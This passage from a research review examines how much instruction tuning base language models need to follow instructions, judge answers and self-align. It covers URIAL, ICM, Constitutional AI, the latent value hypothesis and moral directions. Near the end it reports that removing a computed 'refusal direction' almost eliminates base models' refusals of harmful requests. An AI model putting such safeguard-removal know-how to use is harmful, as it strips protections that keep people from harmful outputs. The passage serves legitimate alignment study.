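Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, another discourages repetition, and the third raises or lowers the probability of 15 fixed words and symbols. None of the rules depends on the request. Without the rule about ending, the win rate fell from 24.4 to 10.4 percent, so much of the model's apparent inability to follow instructions comes from not ending its answers.

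These win rates are against a weak opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples. The researchers thought only one of three sample answers produced with the rules was really good. The result for OLMo is still useful because the model's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining.

To explain why training on answers alone works, Hewitt and colleagues tested how often a model gives the right answer to a request a higher probability than an answer to a different request. Raw Llama-2-7B did so 80.4 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 percent. The base model can evidently match answers to requests, but it gives other continuations a higher probability than either answer. The test is easy, however, because a recipe for tiramisu obviously goes with a request for tiramisu. Passing it doesn't require a model to obey an instruction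 such as "use no more than 50 words".

### Follow-up questions

Most of these experiments used one request per conversation. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL with several newer models and on MT-Bench, where each conversation has a second turn.

| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, first turn | Tuned version, second turn |
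|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL did well on Llama 2 70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had tested it on. On newer models, it fell behind the tuned versions, especially in the second turn. A stronger base model doesn't solve the problem, since even the base version of GPT-4 scored only 5.04 in the second turn. Sun and colleagues' Dromedary-2, which was trained on answers to single messages, had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

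Much of URIAL's success in the first turn depended little on its exemplars. Zhao and colleagues followed Lin and colleagues in always taking the most likely token and penalizing repetition. With these settings, raw Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL. Like Hewitt and colleagues' rules, the settings change how text is drawn from the model without teaching it anything.

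The exemplars do matter when their answers don't match their questions. With six well-chosen exemplars, raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 in the first turn. When the researchers moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. With only the answers, it was 6.98. A base model can therefore learn from a few examples how answers relate to requests, and it will copy that relation just as readily when it is useless.

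URIAL seems to fail in the second turn partly because its exemplars contain only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each exemplar, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original exemplars and added three separately labeled two-turn examples, the score reached 6.71, compared with 7.73 for Meta's tuned version. The lack of two-turn examples therefore accounted for more than half of the gap between URIAL and the tuned version. Doubling the number of added examples to six didn't help.

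SFT makes better use of additional data than prompting does. With the same examples, the benefit of longer prompts leveled off after 10 to 30 examples, while SFT kept improving up to 4,000. On Mistral, SFT on single exchanges almost closed the gap in the second turn as well, although adding the same kind of example to the prompt made second turns worse. Zhou and colleagues had found something similar with far less data. Their model failed in 15 of 42 turns when trained only on single exchanges, and in 1 of 46 after they added 30 dialogues to its training set.

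*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment "to a certain degree". The evidence about conversation fits that conclusion. The ability to answer was largely there before tuning, but the ability to continue from an earlier answer improves with more training in a way it shouldn't if tuning only taught the model which format to use.

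### Can a base model write its own instruction data?

If a base model needs only a cue to follow instructions, it could produce its own SFT data. Self-Instruct builds on this idea, starting with 175 seed tasks. Each prompt gives the model eight example instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and the model writes new ones. A filter discards any that are too similar to existing instructions. The model then writes an input and an output for each instruction, again by imitating examples, and the developers use the results for SFT.

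In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three small base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B) and added a round of reinforcement learning to improve the outputs. Each model wrote 15,000 instructions. The models were much better at writing instructions than at following them. In samples of 100 per model, an annotator found that 90 to 95 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 to 65 percent of the outputs were correct and acceptable.

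Reinforcement learning helped only slightly. On 119 language tasks, Llama 2 7B's average overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.04 with Self-Instruct to 6.16 out of 100, and the other two models gained similarly little. The method also relied partly on outside judgment, because its reward included a score from the OpenAssistant project's reward model. A small base model may learn the form of an answer from its own data, but it will also learn many mistakes, since more than a third of the outputs were wrong.

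### Preference training without SFT

Hugging Face's chat model Zephyr provides other evidence for a real gap. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained its base model, Mistral 7B, with DPO on answers that GPT-4 had rated, with and without SFT on UltraChat first.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
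| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

They conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". The table can't show this because it has no score for the untrained base model. Their sample output suggests a narrower problem, that the DPO-only model had not learned how to end its turn. Asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race, the model correctly answered second, then filled the rest of its reply with the markers that separate the speakers in a chat.

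The DPO loss probably explains this. Preferred and rejected answers both end properly, so the training signal for ending an answer largely cancels out, whereas SFT trains the ending directly. Tunstall and colleagues' answers also came from other models, so the data never included the base model's own endless replies as examples to avoid.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers doesn't have this flaw, because a reply that never ends can receive a low score. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used it to train base models for general chat. A short text introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model then reasons in writing before it answers. A reward model scores only the answer. For each of about 7,500 requests from real users, the model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average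 more likely.

The table compares this with first fine-tuning the model on 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which can go as low as −100. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | Qwen2.5 7B, chat | Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.7 | 16.7 | −20.8 | 17.3 |
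| Reinforcement learning only | 15.6 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 18.0 |
| SFT only | 11.5 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 15.6 | 34.7 | 21.8 |
| The developer's own instruct version | 10.1 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 28.2 |

Base models can learn to chat without SFT, and on these benchmarks they scored higher than the versions that Meta and the Qwen team had tuned with far more data. Starting with SFT still helped, adding about 20 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. But reinforcement learning alone barely changed the IFBench scores, so a model can earn much higher chat scores from a judge without getting better at following exact instructions.

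The reward model is another tuned component. Bhaskar and colleagues started with raw weights, but they trained their models using Skywork, a reward model that had learned from human preferences. When they replaced it with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, the chat score of the Llama model that had been through SFT fell from 35.4 to 14.8. Their experiment shows that a base model can become a chat assistant without example answers, but not that it can do so using only its own judgment.

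### One request at three stages

Suppose a developer gives a base model the principle "If a plan has a serious flaw, point it out first" and the request "I keep my cactus in a dark cupboard. How often should I water it?" The replies described here are invented, but the failures match those in the experiments.

If the prompt contains only the question about keeping a cactus in a cupboard, the model continues it like a gardening forum post, adding that the cupboard is in the hall and asking whether a fern would do well there too. The model may have learned that cacti need light, but it doesn't answer the question, so there is no answer for the principle to guide.

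The developer then adds three exemplars in which an assistant points out a flaw before answering. Now the model explains that a cactus needs bright light and recommends a windowsill and watering every two or three weeks, but it then makes up another user's question about roses. The developer cuts off the extra text and asks the model to put its advice in exactly twelve words. None of the exemplars contains a follow-up, so the model starts a new list of cactus care tips.

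After SFT on 1,000 answers and 30 dialogues, the model mentions the cupboard first, gives its advice and stops. It also treats the follow-up as referring to its earlier answer and replies in one sentence, but that sentence has sixteen words.

### How much tuning is enough

A base model can answer a single request without tuning if the prompt has a few good exemplars and the developer controls repetition and stopping. Context distillation can then make most of this behavior permanent. To handle follow-ups, the model needs training on about a thousand single exchanges plus a few dozen dialogues, or on a few thousand single exchanges alone. Precise instructions are harder to follow. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the instruct versions, which had been through long and complex tuning, got the best IFBench scores, but even those were below 30 percent. These estimates come mostly from small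 models released between 2023 and 2024, and newer base models may need less tuning because their pretraining data contains more assistant text.

A self-alignment pipeline doesn't need a tuned model to write its first answers. Critique and revision are more demanding because together they form a multi-turn conversation, where prompted base models are weakest. A developer can avoid part of the problem by making each step a separate request with its own examples, as Lu and colleagues did in AUTOALIGN. The case for starting from a tuned model is stronger when a step has strict requirements, such as Bell and colleagues' ratings of every answer on every principle, because a small seed set does little to teach such precision.

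## Does the seed supply the ability to critique and judge?

Self-alignment methods must tell good responses from bad ones, because a model that trains on everything it writes mainly reinforces the habits it already has. Researchers disagree about whether a base model can do this. Yuan and colleagues gave their raw model examples of judging before they relied on its scores, and Bai and colleagues used a model already trained to be helpful when they wanted a judge that reasons in writing. Wen and colleagues think pretraining already supplies the concepts a judge needs, so developers only have to draw them out.

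Part of the disagreement comes from treating choosing, critique and revision as one task. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a model answers "two weeks" after a long paragraph about kinds of rice. Choosing means preferring another response that says a few days, which a model can do by outputting a single letter. Critique means pointing out that rice kept for two weeks can cause food poisoning. A complaint about the long paragraph would be fair but would miss the main problem. Revision means rewriting the answer with a safe figure. A model can criticize the figure correctly and then change it to a still unsafe ten days, or complain only about the length and still correct the figure, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another.

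### Choosing the better response

Constitutional AI tested in 2022 whether models could choose the better of two responses, though the test is now mainly of historical interest. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic already had 221 pairs of responses ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but their models got well over 90 percent of these right, so they wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, the better response is both harmless and helpful, and the worse one is evasive. On all 438 pairs, pretrained models answering multiple-choice questions did worse than preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Writing out their reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. Based on the trend, the researchers expected models above 52 billion parameters to be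 competitive with the preference models trained on human labels.

The gain from reasoning is limited evidence about base models, because the judges in this test included helpful RLHF models as well as pretrained ones. The plain multiple-choice labels that pretrained models later supplied for training are better evidence. The probabilities for these labels were reasonably well calibrated, and training on them worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

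Wen and colleagues' internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for labels that predict one another. Its scores show how well raw Llama 3 models can judge. The table gives test accuracy. For the last three columns, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the raw model on the labels named in each heading.

| Task | Raw model, asked directly | Its own ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
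| Is this math solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Is response A more helpful and harmless than B? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one crowdworker each) |

The last row matters most for alignment. The raw model's labels did 2.5 points better than the crowdworkers', a difference of about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The lead is small, but even a tie would have shown that a judge doesn't need human preferences on this task. GPT-4o's labels did no better than the crowdworkers', despite its extensive training on human feedback.

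The second row is less reliable. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ICM's consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct answers. The rule requires answers to the same question to receive the same label if their correct labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome and Moscow must be marked all true or all false. If the model is sure about one, the rule also gives it the correct labels for the others.

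### How little it takes to start a judge

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM account for its performance, using the same datasets and raw Llama 3.1 models. They put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt. On the pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, one such example brought the model within a point of the accuracy it reached with several correctly labeled ones. A random label can't teach a model which responses are better, so the example must help by showing what the task looks like and that "True" or "False" comes next, much as a few exemplars show a base model that an answer should follow a question.

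Some of the earlier near-random results occurred because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space. In Llama models' training text, a space is rarely a separate token before a word. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved results slightly for direct questioning and more for prompts with random labels.

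A cue alone was not enough for math, where accuracy leveled off at about 61 percent with random labels, compared with 68 percent with correct ones. Shrivastava and colleagues closed much of this gap by using the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, and by correcting predictions that contradicted each other. Across the datasets, this procedure recovered 83 to 100 percent of the difference between direct questioning and prompting with correct labels.

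They had less success with ICM itself. Using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, they found that the accuracy of its preference labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labeled all 256 examples. A developer with no correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. This makes ICM a risky choice for an unsupervised pipeline, but it doesn't undermine the main finding, since the simpler methods got similar results.

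Human labels regain their advantage when there are enough of them. Fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The self-labeling methods gained much less, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern on RewardBench, a test of reward models. With Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model, ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6 percent on average, but did worse than training on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored near chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent. A small set of human judgments may therefore do little more than show a base model the task, while a large set can teach it distinctions it couldn't already make.

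*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory in which the supervision comes from pretraining when nobody supplies labels. It describes ICM and related methods as ways to make a model's behaviors jointly more likely. It proves that this amounts to preferring answers with a short description, and that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of any available starting point. That guarantee can still be weak, and the proof doesn't establish which concept the model will settle on.

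### When the judge applies the wrong standard

A constitutional judge has to apply the principle in its prompt, even if another difference between the responses is more noticeable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this with raw Llama 3.1 models. Each model saw pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, with a distraction added to one of them at random. The distraction was extra punctuation, an unusual tense, or a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution. The more noticeable the distraction was to the model, the more accuracy fell.

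The problem was clearer in text classification. One dataset has political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, and another has news comments labeled for different kinds of incivility. The prompt named the feature to look for, but most methods found the most prominent one instead. They did well when asked about political leaning or toxicity, and badly when asked about factual accuracy or a less prominent kind of incivility. Canavan and colleagues also trained some judges on easy problems with correct labels, and combined several judges in the hope that one would be right, but neither remedy was reliable.

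Such errors are worse for training than random ones. If a judge is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are random, a developer can compensate with more comparisons, and the number needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

Dromedary-2's accuracy is 68.4 percent for helpfulness and 54.3 percent for harmlessness, so a developer would need about 18 times as many comparisons for harmlessness, which is expensive but possible. But if a judge prefers the less toxic comment when the principle asks for the less sexually explicit one, more comparisons will only reinforce the wrong preference.

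This is a good reason to doubt that a raw judge can apply a detailed constitution, even if it can recognize harmlessness in general. But Canavan and colleagues tested only models without post-training, so their results don't show that an instruction-tuned judge would follow the stated principle any better.

### Finding the best of its own answers

Judging is harder when the responses are the model's own, since a gap in its knowledge can affect both the answer and the verdict. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from checking its own work. They had base models write 128 answers to each question, with four examples in the prompt. The same model then judged every answer, and they kept only those it rated highly. If $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of model $f$'s answers and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the answers that remain after model $g$ has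 filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the gap is zero, the model's verdicts are no use for choosing training data, even if they look sensible. Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. If 60 percent of a model's answers to a question are right before filtering and 70 percent after, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 25 percent.

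The table gives results for some of the researchers' models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Multiple choice" means the model compares the probabilities of "Correct" and "Incorrect", and the researchers keep the top fifth of answers. "Reasoning" means the model writes an explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict.

| Base model | Accuracy before filtering | Change with multiple choice | Change with reasoning |
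|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.7% | +5.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 |

Most base models can evidently judge their own math well enough to improve their training data. Judging by reasoning gave smaller but steadier gains than judging by multiple choice, which made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's selection considerably worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, at least for some judging methods.

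They also write that small models can't improve themselves because they lack a minimum of instruction following and reasoning. They count Llama-2 7B among these models, although it made small, mostly positive gains in their results. The explanation is plausible but untested, because their main experiments compared base models of different sizes, not the same model before and after tuning. They avoided tuned models there because post-training might already include some self-improvement. In a smaller check, the relative gap rose steadily with size for the three Llama-2 chat models but not for two families of tuned Qwen models.

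*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later found a similar threshold when using ICM on questions about values. It tested two sizes each of Llama-3.1, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3. Examples the model labeled itself were usually nearly as good as human-labeled ones. But with OLMo-3 7B, they led to worse performance than no examples on three of four datasets. Llama-3.1 8B didn't fail as broadly, so parameter count alone doesn't set the threshold.

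The threshold also depends on the task. In Song and colleagues' tests on factual questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than a point from filtering, even the one with 72 billion parameters. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be much easier than solving, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, while the largest rose from 8.8 percent to 25.8 percent. A base model may therefore be able to correct its mistakes in arithmetic but not in history, and a loop that rewards good answers in general will not show this difference.

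Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. Among Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The answers also became less varied, probably because the models settled on wrong answers that they had approved. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came only from following the required answer format. If a project reports only the final score, this formatting gain would look like better self-judgment.

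### What examples of judging add

In Yuan and colleagues' Self-Rewarding loop, the judge must write a justification and give a mark out of 5, which is harder than choosing between two letters. To find out how much the 1,630 evaluation examples contributed, they reran the loop from a model trained on only the 3,200 answers to requests.

| Measure | Without evaluation examples | With evaluation examples |
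|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| Replies given 5 out of 5 that people ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| All replies to a request in the right order | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Training pairs produced in the first round | 541 | 3,964 |
| Training pairs produced in the second round | 429 | 6,942 |

The two versions differed most in how much training data they produced. Both started with the same number of new requests, but without evaluation examples the model didn't always follow the scoring format, and it tended to give answers a score of 4. Tied answers can't be split into a preferred and a rejected one, so the loop discarded most of the requests. Training without evaluation examples still improved the model, but far less than the full version did.

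The model also became better at judging replies, but the gains varied by measure. The examples raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points, but raised the share of top-scored replies that people also ranked best by only 1.9 points. This may be because the examples mainly taught the model to spread out its scores, which alone would raise pairwise accuracy if the researchers counted ties as errors.

The model had written the evaluation examples, so it could evidently produce good judgments some of the time, and the human rankings identified the good ones. But both versions of the judge had already been through SFT, so the ablation doesn't show how raw Llama 2 would have scored answers. A developer who wants to use a raw model as a judge could avoid much of the trouble by asking it to compare two answers and reading the probabilities of "A" and "B", which almost never tie.

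### Does the critique do the work?

Bai and colleagues tested whether their pipeline needs critiques by asking some models to revise an answer without criticizing it first. A preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness scored the revisions. Critiquing first generally made small models' revisions more harmless but made almost no difference for large models.

The researchers also read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable, but many were inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers, so for a large model, most of the improvement must come from the request to revise. That request already names the kinds of content to remove, so the model can follow it without an accurate critique. In the rice example, "remove any dangerous advice" may be enough to make the model remove the mention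 of two weeks.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their results weaken this argument, because if a critique is often wrong and the revision comes out much the same without it, reading the critique is a poor way to learn why the answer changed. Their other reason, that critiques may help find subtler harms, is more convincing. Most of the answers in the experiment had obvious faults, and the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. A good critique would help more with subtler faults.

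Further rounds of revision raised the harmlessness scores but lowered the scores for helpfulness alone. The model followed the instructions even though this made the answers somewhat worse overall, which is different from judging when an answer is good enough.

All these critiques and revisions came from helpful RLHF models, so the test can't show how a raw model would do. But if critiques are optional, a raw model would only need to be able to carry out revisions. This requires instruction following, and worked examples can supply at least some of that ability, as in Lu and colleagues' toolkit. Factual faults are harder to address. Song and colleagues' results suggest that a base model would often fail to notice them, and there is little reason to expect tuning on a few thousand conversations to supply the missing facts.

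### Collapse in a small model

Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B seems to show that small models can't correct themselves. The model collapsed into repeating closing pleasantries, such as wishing the user a great day. Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability that appears only in larger models.

The model had learned to imitate the repeated emojis in its revisions by repeating sentences. Neither missing instruction tuning nor poor judgment can fully explain this, because Zhang had first tuned the model on GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4o assign the preference labels.

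Size may have contributed, but the comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model doesn't isolate its effect. Anthropic's helpful model had been through RLHF, while Zhang's had only been through SFT on another model's answers. Anthropic also mixed about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers into its supervised data, whereas Zhang describes training on 10,000 revised answers alone. The lack of ordinary answers may explain part of the loss of helpfulness, which was concentrated in follow-up questions. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.63 on the first turn and from 5.28 to 4.28 on the second. Each training example paired one question with one answer, the kind of data that had left other models weak in later turns. Song and colleagues also found that the raw version of Llama-3 8B could improve its math answers by checking them, which is evidence against a general inability at this size.

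A follow-up project at Stanford, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), tests whether the data was at fault. It again starts from an instruction-tuned Llama 3-8B. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences and unfinished endings from the revisions, and later from the pairs of answers used for DPO. It was told not to change whether an answer refused or complied. GPT-4o again chose the better answer in each pair. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favored GPT-4o's choice rose from 32 to 68 percent, and the variety of the model's output fell only slightly.

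Zhang takes these figures as evidence that the model no longer collapses, but they describe training, not the finished model's answers. The project had prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition but had not yet run them. Zhang also notes that the new curves resemble the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which ended in a collapsed model, so normal-looking curves are weak evidence that the new model has not collapsed.

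Even a good result would leave the role of the seed unclear, because two outside models now clean and judge the data for a model that was already tuned. Zhang's original plan included a version with a rule-based filter. That version would better test the small model's own abilities, since a rule that deletes repeated emojis adds no judgment about which answers are good.

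## Does the seed supply knowledge of norms?

A constitution rarely defines its main terms, and researchers disagree about where a model learns what people consider harmful or honest. It could learn this in pretraining, since web text is full of people giving advice, apologizing, complaining and arguing about rules. In that case, a raw model given a page of principles may have all the moral knowledge it needs. Or the model could learn it from the tuning before self-alignment, in which crowdworkers reward some answers and mark down others. The principles would then mostly elicit what the model learned from earlier labelers, and a raw model could make little use of them.

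The idea that models learn norms in pretraining is several years old. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) describes a "moral direction" in early pretrained language models that reflects what society considers right or wrong to do. A recent theory applies the same idea to self-alignment.

### The latent value hypothesis

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks how a model can become safer by training on its own verdicts when no new information enters the system. It is unclear why a model that can identify harmful answers would write them, or how its verdicts could help if it can't. Young's latent value hypothesis is that pretraining encodes human values in the model, but ordinary text generation hardly uses them. Under this hypothesis, a constitution retrieves these values as verdicts, and training on the verdicts connects the values to what the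 model writes.

Young states the hypothesis as a linear model. Inside the network, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ corresponds to a vector $h(x,y)$, a long list of numbers. The response's true safety is

$$S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y),\, v^* \rangle + \epsilon(x,y).$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point apart. The vector $v^*$ is the safety direction, and $\epsilon$ is the part of safety that the model's representation misses. The base model's writing habits define the generation direction $w$:

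$$\log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \langle h(x,y),\, w \rangle + g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Finally, a constitution $c$ activates a direction $v_c$, which determines the verdicts. The probability that the model prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(\langle h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2),\, v_c \rangle\big).$$

Under these assumptions, DPO on the verdicts moves the generation direction from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$. For small $\lambda$, the average safety of the model's responses changes by about

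$$\lambda\, \langle \Sigma_w v_c,\, v^* \rangle,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of the representations of the base model's own responses. Training makes the model safer if this quantity is positive. When the responses vary equally and independently in every direction, the condition reduces to $\langle v_c, v^* \rangle > 0$, so the constitution only has to point broadly toward safety.

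Young's abstract mentions a stricter condition, that the constitution's direction matches true values better than the generation direction does. The theorem doesn't require this. But it isn't always enough for the constitution's direction to point toward safety. Suppose safety and detail have a correlation of −0.5 in a model's answers, and the constitution gives detail far more weight than safety. If $v_c$ is (0.3, 0.95), with safety as the first coordinate, the change in safety is proportional to 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.95, or about −0.18, so training makes the model less safe.

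Young also argues that verdicts should normally reflect values better than writing does. If only a small fraction $\eta$ of pretraining text concerns values, the generation direction should have a safety component of about $\eta$. For a constitution with direct questions about harm, that component should be close to 1. But Young assumes the figure for the constitution, so this part of the argument mostly restates the hypothesis rather than supporting it.

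### A good constitution and a harmful one

Young's worked example has two dimensions, the first of which is safety. The safety direction is (1, 0). The generation direction is (0.1, 0.995), so the base model is almost indifferent to harm. A good constitution activates the direction (0.95, 0.31). With $\lambda$ at 1, training gives

$$w + v_c = (0.1 + 0.95,\; 0.995 + 0.31) = (1.05,\; 1.305).$$

Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.63, 0.78). The safety component has risen from 0.1 to 0.63, and the model now clearly favors safer answers.

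A harmful constitution can activate the direction (−0.8, 0.6) instead. The sum is then (−0.7, 1.595), or about (−0.40, 0.92) when scaled to length 1, and the model prefers unsafe answers. The table also gives the results for a penalty four times as strong, which makes $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Constitution | $\lambda$ | Generation direction after training | Safety component at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
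| None | 0 | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| Good | 0.25 | (0.34, 1.07) | 0.30 |
| Good | 1 | (1.05, 1.31) | 0.63 |
| Harmful | 0.25 | (−0.10, 1.15) | −0.09 |
| Harmful | 1 | (−0.70, 1.60) | −0.40 |

The same pretrained model produces both outcomes because its training data includes text from forums that endorse deception or violence and from people who condemn them. Its knowledge of norms therefore includes bad norms. Young suspects that a well-meant constitution could also do harm, for instance through instructions to be authentic or to avoid preaching.

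Even a perfect constitution has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a response's true safety and the best estimate of it from the model's representation, and let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of true safety. A model that picks the safer-looking of two responses then falls short of a judge who sees their true safety by at least

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the shortfall is about 0.11 standard deviations. Young infers that self-judgment will fail on norms that pretraining text barely covers, such as norms that are specific to particular cultures or that emerged later, and that these still need human feedback. So even under a theory in which most moral knowledge comes from pretraining, seed data can still teach a model some norms.

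### The step the theory assumes

Young reports no experiments and assumes that a prompt can activate the right direction. Instruction tuning may matter most for this step. A raw model could encode $v^*$ well but treat a principle as just more text to continue, in which case $v_c$ would be nearly the same for every constitution.

Wen and colleagues' raw model fits this account because it could judge harmlessness but didn't show that ability when asked directly. In Young's terms, Canavan and colleagues' judges applied the wrong standard because their prompts activated the wrong direction $v_c$. Young acknowledges that the theory can't predict a constitution's direction from its wording, so it also can't predict how much tuning a model needs before the wording works.

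### Moral concepts in base models

The theory's other main assumption, that pretraining encodes values as directions, is easier to test. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the tuned version of each. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for each concern, they took the model's average internal state on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average on contrasting scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with a concern lay further along its direction than other posts.

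The separation appeared for all five concerns in all seven base models. Tuning had mixed effects, such as sharpening the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakening it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning reorganizes a moral structure that pretraining has already created.

This only partly supports Young's assumption. The separation was sometimes slight, even though the researchers used the layer of each network where it was greatest. More importantly, recognizing that a post is about fairness is different from knowing what is fair. A landlord's defense of a rent increase and a tenant's complaint about it are both about fairness, but a constitutional judge may have to decide between them.

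When Yu and colleagues added one of these directions to a model's internal state, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily toward the corresponding moral concern in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive to such changes and Mistral-7B about twenty times as responsive, but it made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. Tuning can therefore strengthen the connection between a moral concept and a model's answers, but it doesn't do so reliably.

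### Refusals that may be copies

If base models know what is harmful, some might decline harmful requests before any safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions. Answers counted as refusals if they opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones.

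To look for the mechanism behind these refusals, they followed earlier work on chat models and computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, and a direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base version. In these two models, chat tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

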